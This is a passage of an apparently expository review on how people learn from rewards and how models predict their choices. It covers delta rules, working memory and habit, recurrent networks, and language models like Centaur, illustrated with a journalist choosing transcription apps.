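Learning noise and choice noise have different effects over time. If the journalist opens app B by mistake, she will probably return to app A next week, but if she has misjudged how bad the last transcript was, the error persists and she may use app B for a month. A softmax rule with a low β models each week as a separate accident, so it does not capture the run of B choices. An assistant that allows for learning noise can use her latest choices to correct its estimate of what she now thinks of the apps. In the more volatile condition of *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people chose more variably but updated more precisely, so the two kinds of noise can move in opposite directions.

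### When confidence and action come apart

A person who is sure where the next particle will land should not move her bucket far after one miss. *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues, 2017) tested this link between confidence and action in 24 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 25 matched controls, using a laboratory version of the same bucket task. Before each particle appeared, participants rated how confident they were in the position they had chosen.

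The patients moved the bucket further toward the latest particle than the controls did, with an average learning rate of 0.52 compared with 0.31, and a few of them ignored everything except the last outcome. However, their confidence fell after jumps and recovered with evidence in the same way as the controls', and it closely followed that of a nearly optimal Bayesian learner. The statistical link between changes in confidence and movements of the bucket was weaker in patients (0.05) than in controls (0.12), and weakest in the patients with the most severe symptoms. Vaghi and colleagues conclude that the patients had an accurate picture of their environment but did not use it to guide their actions.

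An assistant that inferred such a user's beliefs from her actions would conclude that she thinks everything is constantly changing, but her confidence ratings contradict that. The separation between action and confidence is narrower than it sounds, because placing a bucket is also a kind of prediction. Patients and controls differed in where they expected the next particle, or at least in where they were willing to bet, but not in how their confidence changed.

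Later studies had mixed results. *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity* also found a weaker link between confidence and action in people with more compulsive traits, but attributed it to inflated confidence, since their actions responded normally to the evidence. Loosen and colleagues found no relation between obsessive-compulsive symptoms and the link, average confidence or learning rates in the 219 people they tested a second time. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) used a different task and also found no weakened link, although it may have had too few participants to detect one. The connection with compulsivity is therefore uncertain. There is better evidence that confidence and action can change differently in the same person, because Ershadmanesh and colleagues, using a different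 task and no patients, also needed different learning rates for choices and confidence ratings.

### From choices to beliefs

Most people become less confident after an apparent change and regain confidence as evidence accumulates. The timing of these shifts is the most useful regularity in these experiments for predicting what a user believes, and an assistant can predict it from the outcomes alone. It can predict much less about an individual. In Loosen and colleagues' data, the strength of the link between a person's confidence and her movements in one session poorly predicted its strength about three months later.

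People's explicit opinions about volatility may be even harder to infer. In *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025), 32 volunteers adapted their learning rates to volatility, but their stated judgements of how volatile and noisy the task was did not follow its actual settings. A user whose choices adapt quickly to app updates may therefore sincerely say that the apps never seem to change.

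Asking the user a direct question can help distinguish models that predict similar choices. After app A's first failure, the Bayesian observer stays with it 72 per cent of the time and the delta-rule learner 78 per cent, so one more choice hardly distinguishes them. But if the assistant asks how likely app B is to produce a usable transcript, the observer's answer is 41 per cent, up from 26 before the failure, while the delta-rule learner's is still 26. People's answers are noisy, and the question may itself make the user think about app B, but a 15-point difference in the answers is much easier to detect than a 6-point difference in the probability of a choice. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) fits both a Beta observer and a delta rule to people's stated judgements of how reliable an automated adviser is.

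## Memory, habit and the limits of simple value learning

The delta rule, the Kalman filter and the hybrid model of the two-step task all assume that a person keeps a running value for each option and adjusts it after every outcome. But people might choose well without keeping such values. The journalist could remember that app A's last transcript was good, or open app A out of habit. Over a few dozen choices, either would look much like value learning, so researchers have needed special experiments and very large data sets to tell the three apart.

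### Errors that people stop avoiding

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets, covering 594 people, from a task that gradually overloads memory. Participants see one picture at a time, such as a cat, and learn which of three keys goes with it. In six of the data sets, the feedback is always truthful. Each block has a new set of two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times in mixed order. People can hold the right keys for two pictures in *working memory*, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once, but they learn more gradually when there are six. Researchers had taken this gradual learning as a sign that a slow value-learning process was filling in for memory.

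People's mistakes can test that idea, because each picture has two wrong keys. Suppose key 2 is right for the cat, and a participant has pressed key 1 twice by mistake but has never tried key 3. A delta rule with α = 0.3 and starting values of 1/3 has lowered the value of key 1 to 0.16. With β = 5, the participant's next mistake will therefore be key 3 with probability 0.70. For every error, Collins counted how often the person had already made that error and how often they had made the other one. With few pictures, people clearly avoided errors they had already made. With six pictures, this avoidance disappeared in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two data sets, people even tended to repeat their old errors late in learning. Random slips can't explain the loss of avoidance, because enough randomness to hide it would have made people much less accurate than they were.

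The usual model of this task mixes two processes:

P(key) = ρ × P_memory(key) + (1 − ρ) × P_slow(key)

Working memory learns from a single result but soon forgets it, and its weight ρ falls as the number of pictures grows. The slow process is a delta rule. Collins tried versions in which the slow process ignored failures altogether, but they still avoided past errors too well, because working memory keeps some influence even with six pictures. Something had to pull people back towards their old mistakes. In the model that fit best, the slow process treats every outcome as a success:

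H ← H + α(1 − H)

H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key. It grows each time the person presses that key for that picture, whether or not the key was right. In the example, two wrong presses of key 1 raise its H from 0.33 to 0.67, and H alone would make key 1 the next mistake with probability 0.85. With six pictures, the opposing effects of habit and memory roughly cancel out.

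This is a more specific form of perseveration than the repetition bonus in the two-step model, since it links an action to a situation. Collins's models also included a separate tendency to repeat the last key press. Models that combined memory and habit fit better than those that combined memory and value learning in all seven data sets, whose participants included children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia. In the seventh, 34 people did a version of the task with unreliable feedback, in which the right key earned a reward only 92 or 77 per cent of the time. The result from that data set is the most relevant to everyday choices, because one failure rarely proves that an everyday option is bad.

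### Two poor learners that succeed together

A habit process that strengthens whatever a person does, regardless of the result, cannot find the better option by itself. Working memory can, but only while there is little to remember. Suppose a journalist has two transcription apps, and app A produces a usable transcript 80 per cent of the time and app B 20 per cent. When she remembers her last result, she stays with an app that worked and leaves one that failed. Whichever app she used last, this gives her an 80 per cent chance of using app A next, because app A works 80 per cent of the time and app B fails 80 per cent of the time. If she is busy and remembers her last result only 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks at random, she opens app A for 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62 per cent of her interviews.

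Now suppose that when she doesn't remember, she follows habit and picks each app as often as she has picked it in the past. If f is the share of past interviews for which she used app A, then

P(A) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × f

Whenever f is below 0.8, this probability is higher than f, so her use of app A grows until it reaches 80 per cent. She now does as well as someone who never forgets the last result, although her habit does not track outcomes. Collins found something similar in simulations of a two-option bandit task. The habit process alone chose at chance level. When working memory had half the weight in each choice, the habit process came to favour the better option, and did so more strongly the more often that option was rewarded. A value learner would do the same, so it can easily be impossible to tell the two apart from ordinary bandit data.

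The cooperation can also fail. Suppose she always opens the app she has used most when she doesn't remember. If that is app A, she opens it 92 per cent of the time. If she happened to start with app B, she opens app A only 32 per cent of the time, and app B remains her habit indefinitely. An assistant that assumed she chose by the apps' true success rates, with β = 5, would infer a liking for app B worth 0.75. She has no such liking, and leaves app B whenever she remembers that it has just failed.

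Like Bush and Mosteller's model, the habit process predicts actions but not beliefs. To say how reliable app A is, the journalist would have to recall particular transcripts, and her answer might contradict what she does.

Collins does not rule out value learning. A model that added value learning to memory and habit fit worse than memory and habit alone, but it could reproduce the pattern of errors. Several studies also tested people without feedback some time after learning, when working memory could no longer help, and found that their choices fit the standard value-learning account. People may therefore store values that affect their choices little during learning but more later.

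### Outcomes that people should ignore

There is direct evidence that people learn from outcomes even when they would be better off not doing so. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) had 504 people choose repeatedly between two of four colours. Each colour had its own slowly drifting chance of producing a coin, and appeared on the left or right at random. Before starting, participants had to answer every question correctly in a quiz that tested, among other things, whether they knew that position didn't matter.

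The researchers then looked at trials that offered two different colours from the trial before, so the last outcome was no help in choosing between them. Even so, people who had received plain instructions chose the same side again 48 per cent of the time after winning a coin and 43 per cent after winning nothing. The figures were 47 and 44 per cent for people who had instead read a story about a wizard who buys coloured leaves, which the wind drops on either side. A habit that ignores outcomes would not produce such a difference.

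The effect survived 600 trials spread over three days and was larger on the third day than on the first. It also appeared when position determined the reward and colour was irrelevant. It appeared again in data from 50 people who had played a story version of the two-step task, so better instructions do not remove it. The effect is small and its influence faded within about three trials, so it could come from a short-lived memory of the last few outcomes. But people with lower working memory capacity showed more of it, which suggests working memory suppresses the effect rather than causing it.

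Both sets of results most plausibly mean that people attach value to whatever they have just done, but that in short experiments these values influence their choices less than memory and habit do. For an assistant, this means that a good transcript may make a user slightly more likely to click the same place on the screen again, even after the apps have changed places.

### Swapping the parts of a model

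Another approach is to train a neural network to predict people's choices, and then see which restrictions make its predictions worse. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, collected 617,871 choices from 862 people. Participants chose among four pictures for 150 trials at a time. Each picture gave between 1 and 100 points, and the rewards drifted independently. The researchers fitted every model to data from 690 people, used 86 others to choose settings such as network size, and tested it on the remaining 86.

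The researchers began with 48 variants of the delta rule. The best had six parameters and included forgetting of unchosen options and a bonus or penalty for repeating the last choice. A *recurrent neural network* was at the other extreme. It passes an internal state from each trial to the next and can carry forward anything about the past that helps it predict. The researchers built models between these two by replacing one part of the hand-written model at a time.

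| Model | What determines the new value of the chosen option | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written model | Its old value and the reward, by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Learned update rule | Its old value and the reward, by any formula | 60.8% |
| Context model | The reward and the old values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory model | The reward and a flexible memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
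| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the record | 68.3% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The small difference between the first and second rows may be the most informative. A network that could learn any update rule learned one close to the delta rule, and predicted no better. So the delta rule is about as good as a model can be if each option's value depends only on its own previous value and the latest reward, and the loss in accuracy comes from that restriction. Versions of the delta rule whose learning rate rose after surprises did slightly better than the best hand-written model, but still far worse than the recurrent network.

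The memory model processes rewards and past choices separately and then adds the results, and it treats all four options alike. Removing these restrictions did not improve its predictions. Unlike the delta rule, the model calculates an option's new value without using the old one, by converting the latest reward directly into a value in a way that depends on its memory. For example, the same number of points counts for less early in a block than later, which makes people explore more at the start. Some parts of the memory track the last few rewards, while others track how high rewards have been over the whole block.

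Eckstein and colleagues also simulated each model on the task and compared its choices with people's. People were more likely to repeat a choice when its rewards had risen than when they had fallen, as if they expected the rise to continue. The simple models predicted the opposite. Suppose one person picks the same option twice and gets 50 points and then 70, while another gets 90 and then 70. A delta rule with α = 0.3 and a starting value of 50 now values the option at 56 for the first person and 64.4 for the second, so it predicts that the second is more likely to choose it again. A Kalman filter makes the same mistake, because its estimate is also a weighted average of past rewards. A Bayesian model would need to assume that rewards follow trends to behave as people did, but the rewards in this task had no trends.

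People's choices also contained long runs of one option, with an average length of 6.9 choices, compared with 4.5 for the model with the learned update rule. Between runs, people cycled through all four options one after another about twice as often as that model did. The memory model reproduced the long runs and came closest to matching the cycles. An assistant with a simple value model would treat such a cycle as four separate lapses, when the user is probably checking her alternatives and will soon go back to choosing one option repeatedly.

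One weakness of this comparison is that each model used a single set of parameters for everyone. A recurrent network can infer from a person's early choices whether they are, for example, a quick or a cautious learner, but a delta rule with fixed parameters can't. Some of the 7.7-point gap may therefore reflect differences between people rather than how any one of them learns. Eckstein and colleagues concluded from further analyses that these differences don't explain their main results, but accepted that they may contribute.

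### Programs written by a machine

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, avoided this weakness by fitting parameters to each individual. They used a language model to write and repeatedly revise short programs that predict the next choice. In the first stage, they kept only programs that predicted well. In the second, the language model simplified these programs, and the researchers discarded any that fell below a set level of accuracy. They did this for five data sets, from people, monkeys, rats (two sets) and fruit flies, and tested the programs on individuals whose data they had not used to develop them.

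The best programs predicted as well as recurrent neural networks on average across the five data sets. On the human data, which came from a four-option task like that of Eckstein and colleagues, the programs were 0.9 percentage points behind the networks but 5.8 points ahead of the best hand-written model. Differences between people are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap.

The human programs seemed at first to contain an ordinary delta rule for the chosen option. When the researchers removed parts of the programs to see which mattered, they found they could replace it with something simpler:

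Q(chosen) ← r

The latest reward replaces the chosen option's previous value, as if the learning rate α were 1. The values of the unchosen options drift towards an average of recent rewards. The latest reward should therefore encourage people to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards from the same option should encourage them to switch, because only the other options' values still reflect those earlier rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data.

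The same rule explains why people prefer rising rewards. Suppose every value starts at 50, the average reward also starts at 50 and moves 30 per cent of the way towards each new reward, and unchosen options move 20 per cent of the way towards that average. If one option gives 50 and then 70 points, it ends up worth 70 and the others 51.2, a lead of 18.8. If it gives 90 and then 70, it is still worth 70, but the others rise to 54.8 and the lead is only 15.2. The lead is therefore larger after rising rewards, the opposite of the order the delta rule gave.

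Two of the human programs also contained an unusual form of perseveration, in which the tendency to repeat a choice built up over a run but reset to zero after a single different choice. In standard models, the longer the run, the more likely a person is to return to the option after an interruption. In the data, beyond a certain length, longer runs made a return less likely. If people treat software the same way, a user who has opened app A twenty times in a row and then tries app B may be less likely to go back than one who had opened it eight times in a row. An assistant that treated the longer run as a sign of stronger preference would predict the opposite.

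Overwriting describes people's choices, but their stated expectations can follow a different pattern. In Piray and Daw's bird experiment, people usually moved the bucket only part of the way towards the last bag. The journalist may well choose her next app because of one good transcript and still give a sensible long-run average when asked how reliable it is.

The programs differed considerably between species, even though the tasks were similar. For rats in a two-step task, removing the model-free values made little or no difference to the predictions. For monkeys, the programs needed a separate measure of an option's novelty that faded at its own rate. Earlier models had given new options a higher starting value instead. Kasenberg and colleagues warn that a program that predicts well may not describe what the brain does, and they treat the programs as hypotheses for new experiments.

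Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks small enough to understand. A network with a single unit carries one number from trial to trial, like a delta-rule learner with one preference, but can update it in almost any way. Networks with one to four units predicted animals' choices between two options at least as well as much larger networks did. People's choices in more complex tasks needed 5 to 20 units, so simple values describe some animals' choices better than people's. When the researchers plotted how a one-unit network's preference changed after each outcome, they could see what kind of learner it had reproduced. One monkey, for instance, became indifferent after repeated failures instead of treating them as evidence for the other option, which is closer to model-free learning than to Bayesian inference.

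Ji-An and colleagues found that, for people in a four-option task, a reward sometimes lowered the values of the options not chosen. In Kasenberg and colleagues' programs, a good reward raises those values. These findings may be compatible, because shifting every option's value by the same amount doesn't change the predicted choices. Even excellent predictions therefore reveal little about what an unchosen option is worth to someone.

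### What a good prediction can hide

A model can predict choices well without having learned how outcomes affect them. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated people whose decision rules were known exactly. In one condition, they chose among four options based only on rewards, learning by a delta rule. A fine-tuned language model given their past choices and rewards assigned their next choices a typical probability of 0.68. When Xie trained the same model on the choices without the rewards, the probability was still 0.62, compared with 0.25 for guessing. People who have found a good option tend to stay with it, so their past choices already contain much of what the rewards would add.

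Xie then kept the choices but replaced the rewards with those that another simulated person had received. Under the true process, the typical probability of the recorded choices fell from 0.70 to 0.09, because someone with those rewards would have chosen differently. Under the language model, it fell only from 0.68 to 0.56. The model had learned to rely on the pattern of choices, so it badly underestimated how much different rewards would have changed them.

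An assistant with this flaw could predict for months that the journalist will open app A and be right nearly every time, until the app starts to fail. It would also predict poorly what she would do if someone fixed app B. Eckstein and colleagues partly guard against this problem by checking that their models behave like people when the models play the task on their own. But researchers can only find out whether a model responds correctly to changed outcomes by changing the outcomes that people receive.

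Language models that write learning models can make an even cruder mistake: they can write programs that use the choice they are supposed to predict, or outcomes that come after it. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* needed an automatic check to reject such programs.

### How much of choice is random

Even the best models of the four-option task failed to predict almost a third of people's choices. If the remaining variation is random, a better model of learning cannot predict it. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, examined this possibility with data from 1,392 people. Participants first followed instructions to try two slot machines four times in total, and then chose freely either once or six times. Exploring is more useful with six choices to come, because a person can still use what she learns,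 and people's first free choice is indeed more variable in that case. The researchers tested whether this extra variability followed a pattern that the usual three-parameter model had missed.

Without information about who was choosing, seven kinds of neural network correctly predicted 81 per cent of choices when one choice remained and 73 per cent when six remained, the same as the simple model. Adding each person's identity raised the figures to 82 and 76 per cent. The gap between one and six remaining choices was present in each person's first game, and giving the networks information from earlier games did not close it. Within the longer games, people became more predictable as the end approached.

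Despite the paper's title, Luo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap does not prove true randomness. The networks had no data on where people were looking, or whether they were bored or distracted. An assistant usually lacks this information too, so the unexplained variation is effectively random to it. A user with a new tool and plenty of time ahead will be harder to predict than one who needs a transcript in ten minutes, so the assistant should be less confident about what the first user will do.

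The same comparison between flexible and simple models can help explain why a model predicts one person poorly. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, reason that if a neural network predicts someone much better than a theoretical model does, the theoretical model is wrong for that person. If the network does no better, the person's choices are probably just noisy. In simulations of three kinds of learner, this test correctly identified whether the theoretical model was right 86 per cent of the time. The researchers then applied it to 54 people who each completed three sessions of the two-step task. The hybrid model predicted people with lower IQ scores less well, but the networks improved on it no more for them than for the others. This suggests that their choices were noisier, rather than that they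 were following a different strategy.

Distinguishing a wrong model from random choices is useful to an assistant, because only a wrong model is worth replacing. But the test measures noise relative to what a network can learn from the available data. In Eckstein and colleagues' data, the recurrent network outperformed the hand-written model by more as they added people to the training set, so with fewer people the test would have classified some of the same choices as random.

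### One user with a short record

The journalist makes one choice a week. If the full gap between 60.6 and 68.3 per cent held for her, the better model would get about four more predictions right in a year. For a user who makes fifty such choices a day, it would get about four more right each day, which might be worth the trouble.

The better models also need far more data than one person can provide. Ji-An and colleagues found that their small networks needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from one animal to outperform hand-written models. At one interview a week, 500 choices would take almost ten years. To pool data, the researchers trained a large network on many individuals, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for a single individual. For a typical mouse, this cut the requirement from 3,000 choices to 350. In people, small networks trained this way outperformed the hand-written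 models with only 150 to 200 choices per person.

An assistant could also skip fitting a model to each person, as Eckstein and colleagues did. Their 68.3 per cent figure was for people whose data had not been used to train the model, which used only their choices and rewards in the task so far. Training it required hundreds of thousands of choices by other people in exactly the same task, and no one has a comparable record of people choosing among transcription apps and judging the results.

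A short program may be a better choice. Kasenberg and colleagues accepted simpler programs only if they kept at least half of the best program's lead over the hand-written model. The simplest that qualified were on average only about 60 per cent as complex as the hand-written models, by a standard measure of how hard code is to understand. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* tested its programs much as an assistant would have to use them, by fitting them to the first half of each person's choices and predicting the second. In a three-option task with 90 choices per person, the programs still beat a standard value-learning model on a measure that penalises extra parameters. So a modest record of a person's choices is enough for a model with the right few parts, if someone has already found those parts in other people's data.

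It is uncertain whether they are the right parts for everyday choices. Participants in these experiments start with no reason to prefer one picture to another and can't look up a review. In Eckstein and colleagues' experiment, they received no bonus for earning more points, which may have encouraged them to try things out or to press keys in a pattern. The next trial also came within seconds, while the last reward was still fresh in mind, so it was easy to overwrite an old value with the latest reward. The journalist may not remember her last transcript when she chooses again a week later.

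Longer gaps might favour the incremental values that these studies failed to find. Wimmer and Poldrack (2021), in *Reward learning and working memory*, point out that the experiences behind ordinary preferences, such as for an apple over a banana, are often hours or days apart. They cite studies in which values learned in widely spaced sessions resisted forgetting, much as habits do. This agrees with the delayed tests that Collins mentions, in which choices again followed the standard account. An assistant should therefore weight the latest result heavily for a user who tries several apps in one afternoon. For a user who tries them once a week, a slowly changing value plus a tendency to repeat past choices is still a reasonable first guess.

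## Language models trained to predict people's choices

A neural network trained on a four-option slot-machine task can't predict which transcription app the journalist will open, because it accepts only option numbers and points from that task. A language model accepts text, and researchers can describe almost any experiment in text, so they can train one model on many experiments and test it on a situation that none of those experiments covered.

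### Turning an experiment into text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, based on the text so far. To make it predict choices, researchers write out a person's whole session in order. The journalist's record would start with a description of the two apps and continue with a line for each interview, with the app she opened and whether the transcript was usable. The model's prediction of her next choice is the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" at the point where that choice appears in the text. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the option she chose. Only the choices count towards the training loss, which is the log-likelihood score used to compare the other models.

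Binz, Akata and colleagues applied this method on a large scale in *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, including bandit tasks, two-step tasks, memory tests and choices between gambles. They started with Llama 3.1, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, kept those parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. They did not give the resulting model, Centaur, a learning rate or a model-based weight, so, like a recurrent network, it has to infer what kind of learner a person is from the earlier part of her session.

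In nearly every experiment that had a standard cognitive model, Centaur did better than that model at predicting people whose data it had not seen. The table converts some of the published scores into the typical probability that a model assigned to the choices people made. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists those scores beside its own results.

| Task | Guessing | Standard cognitive model | Centaur |
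|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-armed bandit with drifting rewards | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Two-step task | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Two slot machines, one or six free choices | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

As in Eckstein and colleagues' comparison, each cognitive model had to use one set of parameters for everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. When Daw and colleagues fitted the hybrid model separately to each of their 17 participants, it scored about 0.50 per choice, the same as Centaur's published two-step score. This doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because the participants were different and the hybrid model was scored on the same choices used to fit it. But it does suggest that part of Centaur's lead comes from adapting to the individual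 rather than from a better account of learning.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, after training it on the spaceship version. It scored 0.51 (lower is better), compared with 0.63 for Llama without the extra training and 0.61 for a hybrid model with parameters from the spaceship data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison score of 0.59, from a hybrid model fitted to other people who had done the magic-carpet task. Centaur still does better, but the two versions of the task differ only in their story.

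Psych-101 provides little evidence about people's beliefs. In two of the experiments that Oh and Gobet list, people typed probabilities or percentages instead of choosing. In one of them, the extra training improved the score from 5.11 to 4.07, which means the model assigned nearly three times as much probability to the numbers people typed. Binz and colleagues published no cognitive model for either experiment, so we can't tell whether a Bayesian observer would have done better.

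### Much smaller models do nearly as well

Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. The next table shows scores on the two-step task before and after this training. The scores for the smaller models are plain averages over three data sets, and those for Centaur and the hybrid model are the published figures.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Typical probability before | Typical probability after |
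|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion (Centaur) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Hybrid two-step model | | 0.60 | | 0.55 |

Training on human choices raises the typical probability by five to eight percentage points, while making the model more than a hundred times larger adds one or two. An assistant would not notice either difference from one prediction to the next. Reaching odds of twenty to one in favour of the better model takes about 30 choices when the gap is 0.10 per choice, as between Centaur and the hybrid model, and almost 200 choices for the two Qwen models.

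Guessing already gives each choice a probability of 0.50, so even the best of these scores leaves most of the uncertainty. The trained models also get similar scores despite their very different sizes, which may mean that they are near the limit of what anyone can predict from these records. Oh and Gobet recommend using the models to estimate that limit, so that researchers can see where a simpler theory could still improve. They add that the training method might be what limits the scores instead.

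Model size matters much more on unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, on the familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. The new experiments are the more relevant test for an assistant, because Psych-101 doesn't include tasks like choosing between transcription apps. Adding participants to the same experiments would probably help little, since each doubling of the training data improved the scores by less than the one before. Adding more kinds of experiment might help more, but Oh and Gobet did not test this. Psych-101 also doesn't link a person's data across experiments, so a model trained on it can't learn how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in the next.

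### What the predictions depend on

Oh and Gobet tested whether their models merely continue the pattern of a person's past choices. They removed parts of the text and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained, averaged over 27 experiments. Without the instructions, 84 per cent remained. When the researchers also replaced the details of what people saw and received with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did slightly worse than guessing. The models did even worse when given only the list of past choices.

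Oh and Gobet conclude that past choices alone are not enough. That is true of models trained on complete text, but their below-chance scores may have another explanation. A model with no information would spread its probabilities evenly and score the same as guessing. A model that scores worse must be making confident mistakes, perhaps because it was never trained on text with those details missing. Xie avoided this by training a separate model on choices alone, and that model still predicted simulated people well. Oh and Gobet agree that past choices help a lot with prediction in two of the tasks, which earlier critics of Centaur had examined. They also masked what people saw together with what they received, so their test doesn't show how much the models rely on outcomes specifically.

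### Running without a person to follow

Suppose the journalist repeats her last choice 90 per cent of the time. A rule that always gives her last choice a probability of 0.9 scores 0.33, or a typical probability of 0.72, without using any outcomes. It misses every switch, but the following week it predicts her new choice and is usually right again. If the rule generates the choices itself, it stays with one app for about ten interviews on average, then switches at random. In the long run it uses each app half the time, even if one of them has stopped working.

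Namazova and colleagues therefore tested Centaur in both ways. In the first test, one option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated delta-rule learner, rather than people, better than an untrained version of Llama did. Each model then made its own choices and saw the results. On average, Centaur moved only weakly towards the newly better option. In some runs it kept choosing the old one to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The untrained Llama switched more like the delta-rule learner did.

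The second test used human data from the task with one or six free choices, in which people explore more when they have six left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a delta rule did, but when it made the choices itself, it did not explore more when it had six left. The third test was a card-sorting task not in Psych-101. People have to discover from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a model designed for the task. When it did the task itself, it made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

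A more favourable result comes from the two-step task, where Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own and estimated how much planning its choices showed. Da Pelo and colleagues recount that the estimates had two peaks, as they do in people, with some runs mostly model-free and others mostly model-based. So Centaur can sometimes reproduce the range of human strategies, but it may not do so in other tasks.

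One likely reason for the failures is that training always supplies a real person's history. When the person reacts to a bad outcome, the reaction appears in the text, and the model can use it to predict the next choice. In a simulation, the model has to generate that reaction itself. An assistant can therefore predict the journalist's choice tomorrow from a complete record more easily than it can predict how her habits would develop over two months if it moved app B to another menu. The second task requires simulating her choices, and a good score on the first is weak evidence that the model can do that.

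### Can an untrained model match Centaur?

Da Pelo and colleagues dispute that Centaur's success is evidence of how people think, and use the two-step task as their main case. They gave a document about the task's rewards to five general-purpose language models that had not been trained on Psych-101. They asked each model for 150 answers to each of 300 decisions and used the share that matched the human choice as the model's probability for that choice. The scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.58 (lower is better), close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the hybrid model's 0.61.

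The researchers added a control that undermines this comparison. When they removed information about the current trial's reward from the documents, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as guessing. The documents therefore seem to have contained information that a person would not have had when choosing. The control suggests that untrained models predict these choices poorly, in line with the scores before training in Oh and Gobet's experiments.

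The paper's philosophical argument, that a match in choices doesn't establish a match in process, does not depend on those scores. Da Pelo and colleagues list what they think a human-like learner needs in this task, including gradual updating after each outcome, planning from the routes, and a limited memory. They find that Centaur meets only one requirement, keeping earlier events available. Because its parameters don't change during a session, they conclude that it doesn't update gradually. This seems too strict, since a network can also keep a running estimate in its internal activity, as the recurrent networks trained on bandit tasks do.

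For an assistant, a difference in process matters once circumstances change and the two processes no longer agree.

### Replacing the rewards

Xie measured that disagreement directly in simulations. The predictions of a language model trained in the same way as Centaur barely changed when Xie replaced each simulated person's rewards with someone else's. Xie also compared the errors of several models, defining error as half the sum, over all options, of the absolute difference between the model's change in probability and the true change. Suppose replacing the journalist's outcomes should lower her probability of opening app A from 0.8 to 0.3, but a model lowers it only to 0.7. The model's change is wrong by 0.4 for each of the two apps, so its error is half of 0.8, or 0.4.

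In the first task, simulated people learned about four options by a delta rule and chose by rewards alone. A delta rule with one set of parameters for everyone gave their choices a typical probability of 0.57, well below the language model's 0.68. But the delta rule's reactions to the replaced rewards were more accurate, with an error of 0.41 against the language model's 0.54. An assistant that picked its user model by prediction score would therefore have picked the language model, which was less accurate about how rewards affect choices.

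The second task had 25 squares on a grid, and neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. The simulated people used what they found on one square to judge the squares nearby. The language model did better than the delta rule on both measures, with a typical probability of 0.14 against 0.11 and an error of 0.37 against 0.49. The delta rule had the right form for the first task, but it couldn't apply what it learned about one square to the others. A simple model's reactions can therefore be more trustworthy than a flexible one's if its form is roughly right, but a designer can't tell from a good prediction score whether it is.

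Even the correct reactions in these tests are slightly artificial, because Xie changed the past rewards but kept every past choice. Someone who had received different rewards would soon have chosen differently. The test therefore measures how a model responds to an altered record, not what would have happened if the rewards had really been different.

### A two-step model drawn from a language model's features

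Language models can also help researchers improve the simple models. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted features of a language model's internal activity into 270 groups and labelled each group by the kind of text that activated it. They then looked for participants in the two-step task whose choices the language model predicted better than the hybrid model did, and checked which groups were active. One AI agent used this information to suggest strategies that the hybrid model lacked, and another turned them into code. The new model allows for missed responses, lets the balance between planning and stored values vary with uncertainty, and adds effects of earlier trials and rule-like switching.

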